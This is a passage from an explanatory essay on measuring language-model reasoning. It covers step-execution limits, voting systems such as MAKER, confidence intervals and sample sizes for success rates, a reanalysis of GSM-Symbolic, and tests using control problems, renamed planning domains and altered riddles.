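The reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in one answer. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If accuracy per step is constant, a 50% success rate over 2,100 steps means about one error in 3,000 steps. These figures are from September 2025 and concern adding numbers. Neither they nor the puzzle size at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed gives a 2026 model's limit on the Tower of Hanoi, so a claim about that limit needs a new test.

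Sinha and colleagues argue that the failures in the Apple experiment were also failures of execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. This fits the finding that giving the models the procedure didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains little from reading it again. Mirzadeh used the same finding to argue that the models' process isn't logical. They largely agree about what happened on the Tower of Hanoi, but disagree about whether accurate execution is part of reasoning or a separate skill.

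### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues took execution much further with MAKER, a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves without a mistake. A puzzle with 20 disks, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced only one move, so the model never had to handle a long history. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other.

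Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that they all go either to the right move or to one particular wrong move. If p is above one half, the probability of getting all s moves right is

$$\left(\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}\right)^{s}.$$

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of completing twenty disks is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. Voting works so well because independent answers rarely contain the same mistake. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, however, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The system also discards badly formatted answers, partly to avoid mistakes that several answers share.

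The Gemini experiment is a useful comparison, although its prompts and model were different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also divided the task into small requests, but had no vote to correct mistakes, and Gemini failed at about 255 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used voting to correct each move before going on to the next. They report that fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough, so the million moves don't show that a model had become accurate enough to do the task alone.

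The result depends on the whole system, including the software that tracks the position and counts the votes, and on the people who decided what one step should be. It refutes the claim that a system built on language models must break down after a few hundred moves. It does not show whether one model can write a list of 255 correct moves in a single answer, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open what the earlier failures mean for whether models reason.

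*LEAD* (2026) compares long answers with isolated single steps on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In the isolated version, the model receives only the current position and has to give one move and the position that follows. Scoring can then distinguish a wrong choice of move from a mistake in working out the new position after a correct move.

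## Calculating how uncertain a success rate is

A tester who scores 50 answers gets an estimate of the true success rate R, and another 50 instances from the same generator would probably give a slightly different estimate. To win the A::B contest, a prompt had to solve 45 of 50 rows, the 90% named in the claim. But a prompt whose true rate is 80% or 95% can also score 90% on 50 rows, so the tester has to work out which true rates are consistent with the score.

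### An interval for one success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of tests. The textbook method starts from the observed rate p̂ on n instances and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula assumes the errors follow a normal distribution, which works for large samples but can give absurd results for small ones. For 10 correct answers out of 12, it gives a range of 62% to 104%. For 12 out of 12, it gives exactly 100%, even though a model that sometimes fails could also get all 12 right.

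The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every rate R for which the observed rate is no more than z = 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from R instead of from p̂:

$$|\hat p - R| \le z\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in R, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

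For 45 out of 50 the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, and for 10 out of 12 it is 55% to 95%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, also missed the true rate too often. The Wilson interval did well at all four sizes.

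A Bayesian interval can be calculated by initially treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For 45 successes out of 50, this gives 79% to 96%, the same range as the confidence interval, so the choice between them matters little here. But with the Bayesian interval, the tester can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in that range, given the starting assumption. A confidence interval only guarantees how often intervals calculated the same way would contain the true rate over many tests.

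### The two pass marks as tests of a 90% rate

A pass mark should let good prompts through and keep bad ones out. The table gives the probability that a prompt passes each of the contest's marks, assuming the rows are independent random draws.

| True success rate | Passes 45 of 50 | Passes 10 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.07% | 25% |
| 80% | 5% | 56% |
| 85% | 22% | 74% |
| 90% | 62% | 89% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% |

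The mark of 45 usually excludes prompts with a true rate of 80%, but a prompt that just meets the claim, at 90%, still fails 38% of the time. The mark of 10 out of 12 excludes very little, since a prompt with a true rate of 80% is more likely to pass than to fail.

The figures for twelve rows are approximate, because VictorTaelin's twelve rows apparently covered every difficulty level instead of being drawn purely at random. Fixing the mix of easy and hard rows makes the score vary less than purely random draws would.

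Using more rows reduces both kinds of error. With 82 rows and a pass mark of 72, a prompt with a true rate of 80% still passes only about 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% passes 81% of the time. Showing that a rate is above 90% is harder. With 50 rows, the pass mark would have to be 49 for a prompt with a true rate of 90% to pass less than 5% of the time. A prompt with a true rate of 95% would then pass only 28% of the time.

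### Many entries

Unlimited entries weakened the contest's pass mark. A prompt with a true rate of 80% has a 4.8% chance of scoring 45 or more. If twenty such prompts are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{20} \approx 63\%.$$

If a prompt passes by solving at least 10 of 12 rows, even one that solves only half of all rows has a 1.9% chance of passing. With twenty such prompts, there is a 32% chance that at least one passes.

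These figures overstate the risk if every prompt faces the same rows, because an easy set helps all the prompts at once and the results aren't independent. They also describe twenty prompts of equal quality, while contestants could test their prompts before entering them. The 63% therefore shows that a single pass is weak evidence when many people are trying, but it isn't the probability that the contest's winner was below 90%.

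The organizer can test the apparent winner again on 50 new rows. The chance that at least one of twenty prompts with a true rate of 80% passes both rounds is about 4.5%. But a prompt with a true rate of 90% passes both rounds only 38% of the time, so a larger second round would be fairer.

### When every answer is wrong

A model that gets 0 out of 25 may still have a true success rate well above zero. If the true rate is R, the chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − R)²⁵. This chance falls to 5% when R is 11.3%, so 11% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n failures and no successes is

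$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A score of 0 out of 12 leaves success rates of up to 22% possible, and 0 out of 100 leaves rates of up to 3%. A tester needs 299 failures and no successes to support the claim that a model solves fewer than 1% of instances. The same calculation applies to perfect scores, so 25 out of 25 leaves a failure rate of up to 11% possible.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four difficulty levels. At the hardest level, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.0%, Kimi K2 1.0% and GPT-5 5.7%. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/105, which suggests five attempts at each of the 21 kinds. Kimi K2's 1.0% would then be a single correct answer. If each attempt was at a separate instance, a score of 0 out of 105 limits the average success rate over the 21 kinds to about 2.8%. For any one kind, the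 score is only 0 out of 5, so the success rate could be as high as 45%.

### More instances or more attempts

So far, each instance has had one attempt. When a tester makes several attempts at each one, the success rate varies for two reasons. The generator might have produced unusually easy or hard instances, and the model might have solved those instances more or less often than it usually would.

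Suppose that a tester draws n instances and makes k independent attempts at each. The model solves instance i with probability pᵢ, so the average score on that instance has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. The pᵢ also differ from one instance to the next, with variance Var(p). Adding the two parts and averaging over n instances gives the variance of the overall success rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right)$$

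The standard error is the square root of this. With one attempt per instance, the two parts add up to R(1 − R), which gives the ordinary formula for a proportion. More attempts per instance reduce only the second part, while more instances reduce both.

For example, say a model solves half of all rows with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. R is then 60%, Var(p) is 0.09 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.15.

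| Instances | Attempts at each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 9.8 points |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 31 points |

A thousand answers therefore give a much more precise estimate of the success rate when they come from a thousand different rows. If the tester makes repeated attempts, a simple way to get the standard error is to average the scores for each instance, then divide the standard deviation of those n averages by √n.

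This method doesn't work with a single instance because there is no second average to compare with the first. Suppose a model attempts one row 25 times and solves it 20 times. The Wilson interval of 61% to 91% applies only to the model's success rate on that row. Other rows might all be harder, and more attempts at the same row would not show whether they are.

This isn't a problem for a claim about the standard Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. That class has only one instance, so all 25 attempts are relevant.

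At temperature zero, each pᵢ is close to 0 or 1, so the second part of the variance almost disappears and extra attempts at each puzzle are mostly a waste of money.

### Instances from the same template

A similar problem arises when a generator fills in templates. A model that has trouble with a question about toys will probably also have trouble when only the number of toys changes. Fifty variants of one template are therefore less informative than fifty unrelated questions. The variance formula can be used here with templates in place of instances and variants in place of attempts.

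The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Apple researchers first released in 2024. They turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. They then made 50 variants of each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. They tested 25 models, mostly small ones that anyone could download.

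Google's Gemma2-9b-it, for example, averaged 79.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points across sets. If all the templates were equally hard for it, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual figure is smaller because every set contains the same easy and hard templates, which makes the sets more alike.

We can use this difference to work out how much the templates vary. The variance within templates is 100 × 0.030² ≈ 0.09, and the total is 0.791 × 0.209 ≈ 0.165, which leaves about 0.075 between templates. The standard error for questions from new templates is then about 2.8 points, the same as with about 210 unrelated questions. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give 0.6 points. Even with a million variants of the 100 templates, the standard error would still be nearly 2.8 points.

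For groups of related questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the answers within each group vary together. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this correction was still unreliable when there was little data. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

### Comparing two models on the same instances

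In the second part of the A::B contest, one prompt solved 8 of 12 rows and another solved 11 of 12. Suppose both faced the same rows, and the second solved everything the first did plus three more. If the prompts were equally good, each of those three rows would be equally likely to favour either one. All three would favour the same prompt 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the second prompt was better. The chance would fall below 5% only if there were at least six rows that one prompt solved and the other didn't, all favouring the same prompt.

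This is a paired comparison, and it uses only the instances that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest don't help to decide which model is better.

Testing two models on the same instances, called pairing, is useful because an instance's difficulty affects both models. Say model A solves 80 of 100 instances and model B solves 70. If they had different instances, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 10 ± 12 points, which includes zero. If they had the same instances, suppose A alone solved 14 of them and B alone solved 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur 3% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, but the paired test gives stronger evidence that A is better.

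A tester should therefore give every model the same fresh instances and publish each model's result on every instance. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal formula is also unreliable for paired differences in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian calculation that includes the pairing. If scores are right-or-wrong, a simple alternative is to test whether one model is better by counting the instances that only one of them solved.

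### The drops in GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that all the models did worse on the new variants than on GSM8K. The drops in their main chart range from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for an early version of Mistral-7b. They suggest that the original questions may have leaked into the training data, and more broadly that the models copy reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically.

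But the figures in the chart match a comparison with the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, most of which have no variants in the new test. The table below uses the 100 original questions instead. The last column shows the drop divided by the standard deviation between sets.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 | 3.3 |
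| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 | −0.9 |

If the originals were no different from the variants, a model's score on them would be like its score on one more set of variants, and would fall more than two standard deviations from the variants' average only about 5% of the time. By this rough standard, Phi-2 and Gemma2-9b-it have real drops and the other four models do not. Two of those four did slightly better on the variants.

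Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 set scores with the original score as though the original score were exact. By this test, Gemma2-9b-it's original score is about 19 standard errors above their average. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a large error of its own. By the same test, o1-mini's improvement of 1.5 points is highly significant, so a tester who trusted the test would also have to believe that new numbers made the questions easier for that model.

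*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reanalysed the published *GSM-Symbolic* results using Fisher's exact test, which allows for error in both scores. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and the early Mistral-7b) did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

Two of these four results probably come from mistakes in the original table. Gemma-7b and its assistant version, Gemma-7b-it, scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the table gives both 25.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical results on the variants. Different models are very unlikely to match this exactly over 5,000 questions.

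Fisher's test is also too cautious here, because it treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions. A template's difficulty affects both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when we subtract one from the other. Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't take this into account.

They also looked for a general decline by comparing scores across seven models from different families. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, so this is weak evidence of a decline. The evidence may be even weaker because all seven models answered the same questions, so a few unusually easy originals could have raised all their scores together.

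The original paper also treats a wider spread in success rates on harder questions as a sign that the models rely on pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that the spread is greatest when the success rate is near 50%, so it widens as a high rate falls toward that point. This is right, but it may not explain all of the widening. Gemma2-9b-it's success rate fell from 84.4% on the easiest version to 41.8% on the hardest, which should raise the standard deviation from about 3.6 to 4.9 points, but it rose from 2.4 to 6.0.

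### Larger numbers in the new questions

The variants were also a slightly different kind of question from the originals. In the published example, the original question has 62 toys in total and the answer is 14. The template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original question.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers only one template out of 100, so it shows that larger numbers could explain such a drop, not that they did.

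Apple's researchers had considered this problem. They found more three-digit answers among the variants, but argued that modern models can handle numbers of that size. Gemma2-9b-it and Phi-3-medium got nearly all additions with answers of up to four digits right. The argument is convincing for those two models, but it doesn't cover weaker ones.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the downloadable models again and had results for every question. They used a mixed model, a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

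$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2\gamma + u_t$$

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uₜ is an adjustment for template t. The γ term measures the size of the numbers in the question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The sum is 5.1 for the original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 8.1 for a variant with 60, 70, 80 and 350. If β₁ is negative, the model does worse on variants than on originals from the same templates with numbers of the same size.

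Without the term for number size, eight of the 20 models had a significant change. Gemma-7b was not among them, although it had the largest drop in Apple's table. This supports the suspicion that the table is wrong. If nothing had changed for any model, we would expect about one significant result in 20 tests. Eight is far more, although the results aren't independent because the models answered the same questions.

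The new questions did contain larger numbers overall. When Długosz and colleagues included γ, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Number size may not fully explain those four, because the data can't precisely separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of a question being new. A real effect can lose significance for that reason alone.

Długosz and colleagues first fitted the mixed model once for each language model, but some of the fits failed. They then switched to bootstrapping, resampling the templates 2,000 times, and two models' results were no longer significant. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues suggest that bootstrap intervals are somewhat too narrow with around 100 data points, so eight significant results may still be slightly too many.

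The lack of a significant result for the other twelve models is also not evidence that their scores stayed the same. With only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a three-point drop, however many variants the researchers generated.

Part of the original claim therefore still holds. Several small models from 2023 and 2024 probably did worse on the variants, though larger numbers may explain part of the difference. The results don't show that every model did worse, and GPT-4o's scores hardly differed. Długosz and colleagues tested no models above 30 billion parameters and none of the newest ones, so their results don't apply to the leading models of 2026.

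The strongest result in *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a separate test, in which the researchers added an irrelevant detail to each question. One question asks how many kiwis Oliver picked and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The drops in accuracy ranged from 17.5 points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Phi-3-mini, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. Chance can't explain drops that large, although the statistics don't show what caused them.

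### How many instances a claim needs

A tester can estimate how many puzzles a test needs before collecting any answers. The table assumes independent, newly generated puzzles with one attempt at each. For claims that a rate is above some value, or that one model is better than another, a tester who uses the listed number of puzzles has about an 80% chance of finding support for the claim if the true rates are as stated.

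| Claim | Instances needed | Result or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is known to within 10 points | 93 | True rate near 50% |
| The rate is known to within 5 points | 381 | True rate near 50% |
| The rate is above 80% | 82 | At least 72 correct; true rate 90% |
| The rate is above 90% | 180 | At least 169 correct; true rate 95% |
| The rate is below 10% | 29 | None correct |
| The rate is below 1% | 299 | None correct |
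| A 90% model is better than an 80% model | About 200 per model | Different instances for each |
| A 90% model is better than an 80% model | About 110 | Same instances; only the better model solves 12%, only the other solves 2% |
| An 85% model is better than an 80% model | About 900 per model | Different instances for each |

If the claim covers several puzzle sizes separately, each size needs its own sample. Testing the claim that a model solves more than 90% of A::B rows at every length from 12 to 20 tokens would take 9 × 180 = 1,620 rows. Even then, a model with a true rate of 95% at every length would have only about a 15% chance of passing at all nine, so a fair chance of confirming the claim requires considerably more rows at each length.

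## Testing what produces the successes and the failures

Models can reach the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose a tester makes A::B rows by starting from finished rows and running the two swapping rules backwards to scramble them. Solving such a row never removes any tokens, so a model that only moves the left-facing tokens to the front gets every answer right. A model that applies all four rules also gets them right, and so might a model that practised on thousands of A::B rows in training. The tester has to change the puzzle to find out which explanation is correct.

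### Ways to change a puzzle

| Change | Example with A::B | What a fall in success suggests | What else could cause the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary details that don't matter | Exchange the letters A and B throughout a row | The model depends on features of particular rows | Chance, if the test is small |
| Rename the elements | Replace the four tokens with invented words | The model depends on familiar names | The new names are longer or easier to confuse |
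| Change one rule | Let `B#` and `#B` change places instead of vanishing | The model uses a remembered rule or an old shortcut | The new puzzle is harder |
| Enlarge the puzzle | Use twenty tokens instead of twelve | The model's method only works on small puzzles | A longer solution leaves more room for slips |

Changing a rule is often the most informative of these, but the tester has to check how often the change affects the answer. With the rule change in the table, the answer to `B# A# #B #A B#` becomes `#B B# B#`, while the old rules give `B#`. The two sets of rules give the same answer whenever no `B#` comes anywhere before a `#B`. A model that ignored the change would therefore still score 63% on random five-token rows, but only 16% on twelve-token rows and 2% on twenty-token rows.

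Small effects are hard to interpret. *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the clues in logic puzzles, which leaves the answers unchanged. The success rate of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relations and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered the seating score by 3.1 percentage points but raised the family score by 2.7. The paper suggests that the distraction may have interrupted a faulty pattern in the model's reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation for a gain that small, unless the test had around a thousand puzzles or more.

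A control problem is a puzzle, usually an easier one, that contains part of the original. If a model fails the original and passes the control, the part they share probably didn't cause the failure.

### The Alice in Wonderland puzzle

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, combined control problems with changes to irrelevant details. In their puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They used four variants:

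| Variant | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

They also used three types of prompt. One asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and the third allowed only the final answer. Each model attempted each variant at least 30 times with each type of prompt. Most of the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

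A June 2023 version of GPT-4 almost never solved variant 3 and almost always solved variant 4, with all three types of prompt. Chance can't explain the difference, given 60 attempts at each variant.

GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four variants with the prompts that let it write out its reasoning. A model that solved each variant 48% of the time would have the same average but would be very different to use. If its attempts were independent, that model would have a 96% chance of solving any given variant at least once in five attempts, while GPT-4 would probably fail variant 3 all five times.

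Taking a vote among several answers wouldn't help either. On variant 3, GPT-4 usually answered 4, the number of sisters in the question, so the wrong answer would win.

Only two other conventional models, GPT-4o (59%) and Claude 3 Opus (51%), averaged above 40%. Many scored close to zero on every variant, so similar results on all variants are a good sign only when the success rate is high.

### What the control problems rule out

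The researchers made three control problems by keeping the sentence about Alice's family and changing the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these, and most of the large differences between variants disappeared. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models can read the numbers, handle family relations and add. They attribute the failures to a generalization deficit, meaning that the models don't recognize the same structure in every variant.

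The controls make it unlikely that trouble with reading or arithmetic caused the failures. But none of them requires the model to take the brother's point of view and count Alice as one of his sisters. A model that skips this step answers M, which is the mistake GPT-4 usually made. Skipping the step wouldn't by itself explain why GPT-4 failed with one set of numbers and not with another. A fourth control could ask whether Alice is one of her brother's sisters. If models passed that too, the structural explanation would be more convincing.

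### Whether the variants are equally difficult

Four variants are very few, and the researchers acknowledge the variants' lack of diversity as a key limitation. When results range from almost 0% to almost 100%, the average for the whole template has a standard error of around 20 points if only four instances are tested. There are only 49 pairs of numbers from 1 to 7, so a tester could try them all.

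The variants also differ in word order, not only in their numbers. Sisters come first in variants 2 and 3, and brothers come first in variants 1 and 4, so GPT-4's best and worst variants differ in both respects. Testing each pair of numbers in both orders would separate the effect of word order from the effect of the numbers.

In one of the harder puzzles, only one number, M, changes. Alice has three male colleagues and M female ones, and Bob has two female colleagues and one male one. Matilda belongs to both circles, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. The answer is again M + 1. OpenAI's o3-mini solved this more than 90% of the time when M was 1 and less than 10% of the time when M was 6. The researchers elsewhere describe o3-mini's fluctuations as weak, so their results for this model are mixed.

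But these two variants may not be equally difficult even for people, although their solutions have the same form. When Alice has one female colleague, that colleague has to be Matilda. When she has six, a solver can easily forget that Matilda is one of them and answer 8 instead of 7.

A more general objection is that variants that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. How much this matters depends on the cause. If a model received some numbers in a garbled form, its failure would be weak evidence about its reasoning, but this is unlikely because the control problems use similar numbers. If it does better with some numbers because it saw similar sentences more often in training, then it has no method that works for all numbers, as the researchers claim, and the objection only redescribes the failure.

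A single family of puzzles also can't show how common such failures are. For example, GPT-4o's average hardly changed on the templates in *GSM-Symbolic*, although that average might hide large differences within individual templates, as GPT-4's 48% does.

### Reasoning models and high scores elsewhere

Nezhurina and colleagues left the original puzzle out of their tests of reasoning models because newer models might have trained on it. One replacement is about Alice's male and female friends instead of her siblings. The table compares four models' results on this version with their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

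| Model | MATH-500 | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The reasoning models did much better on average than conventional models, and the large conventional models scored below 20% on this puzzle and two related ones. But most reasoning models' scores varied greatly between variants. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports the same pattern for distilled models, which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model.

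The 0.3% score looks strange next to 94.3% on MATH-500. A formatting problem or a consistent misreading of the question could produce a score near zero, so a tester should read the answers before treating the result as a failure of reasoning.

The study has no results for the leading models of 2026. Testing them on the original puzzle now would provide weak evidence, because the puzzle has been public since May 2024. A new template with many more variants would be better.

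### Training on the puzzle

Nezhurina and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on their own puzzle. Its success rate started near zero on all four variants. After training on examples from the template, mixed with ordinary instructions, it solved most variants almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice.

They then gave the trained model a closely related puzzle. Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Bob is also her brother. The model still did badly. It had learned to answer one kind of question but not to include the person left out of the stated count.

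The training examples included the four test variants themselves, so the high scores don't show that the model can solve new ones. It may have only memorized four answers. To find out whether it learned the template, a researcher would train it on some pairs of numbers and test it on others. In either case, the failure on the related puzzle is still evidence about what the model can do.

The researchers use this result to explain a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved the original puzzle almost every time but did badly on the related one. They suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. This is possible, but they couldn't inspect the data, and the model came out in June 2024, only weeks after the puzzle. The Llama experiment shows that training on a puzzle can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

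The same reasoning applies to A::B, since newer models may have trained on rows from its public generator. Success on fresh rows would then be good evidence that a model can solve other A::B rows, but weak evidence that it can follow rules it has not trained on.

To test that broader ability, a tester can generate new rules as well as new rows. Each of the four facing pairs could either vanish or turn into a left-facing token followed by a right-facing one, with any letters. This gives five possible outcomes for each pair and 5⁴ = 625 sets of rules, including A::B. Under every set, as under the original rules, each starting row leads to exactly one final row. Since many of these rules change letters, matching brackets often gives the wrong answer. Solving rows under a hundred of these rule sets would be much better evidence of general rule-following than solving a thousand A::B rows.

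Evidence on how far such training transfers is mixed. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a language model trained on planning problems, including Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. None of the model's plans were valid when the Blocksworld problems used different words, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "overcome" for stacking one. The model tended to use the original actions instead of the new vocabulary.

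s1.1-32B, the best model in the table above, is a more encouraging case. Its developers trained it on only about a thousand worked solutions unrelated to the Alice puzzles, yet it did far better on those puzzles than the model they started from. Practice in writing out reasoning seems to have helped with a puzzle outside the training set, although large differences between the variants remained.

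### Planning puzzles with meaningless names

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested renaming on newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto target squares) and Miconic (taking passengers to their floors in a lift). Each task lists the available actions, the starting situation and the goal, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A separate program checked every plan.

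The researchers also replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. This leaves the logical problem unchanged, so it has no effect on conventional planning programs. They gave every model one attempt at each version of each task, without tools. The Gemini 3.1 Pro results come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
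|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1's few successes depended entirely on the normal names. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names were random, so normal names helped it, but it solved many tasks without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 tasks, few enough that chance may explain part of the loss. It solved four more package-delivery (Transport) tasks with random names than with normal ones.

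Random strings also make a task longer, and they are harder to copy without mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of its failures may therefore reflect the extra work of keeping track of the names. A tester could check this by using short invented words instead, which have no helpful meaning but are easier to copy.

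Renaming also can't completely disguise a famous puzzle. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, but never the other four. Corrêa and colleagues warn that earlier exposure may have helped with the domains it identified.

With the names changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven in each group. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize. This is good evidence that the model can plan without familiar names and without explicitly identifying the puzzle. It may still have trained on similar tasks and used what it learned without naming the domain. Changing the rules of a domain would test this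 better than changing its names.

GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, far longer than the 255 moves at which the models tested by Shojaee and colleagues were failing. Long plans for moving passengers can be repetitive, so step counts alone don't show how the two puzzles compare in difficulty. But this plan rules out a general limit of a few hundred steps for language models.

### Riddles without the trick

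A small change to a riddle can make the familiar answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that the best of eleven models were almost perfect on well-known puzzles but did much worse on slightly altered ones. Many of their mistakes came from recalling the solution to the original. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 pairs of riddles, nine models and 100 people. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick and the answer is simply that one night has passed.

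Each model answered all 60 questions ten times. Each person answered six, three of each kind.

| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

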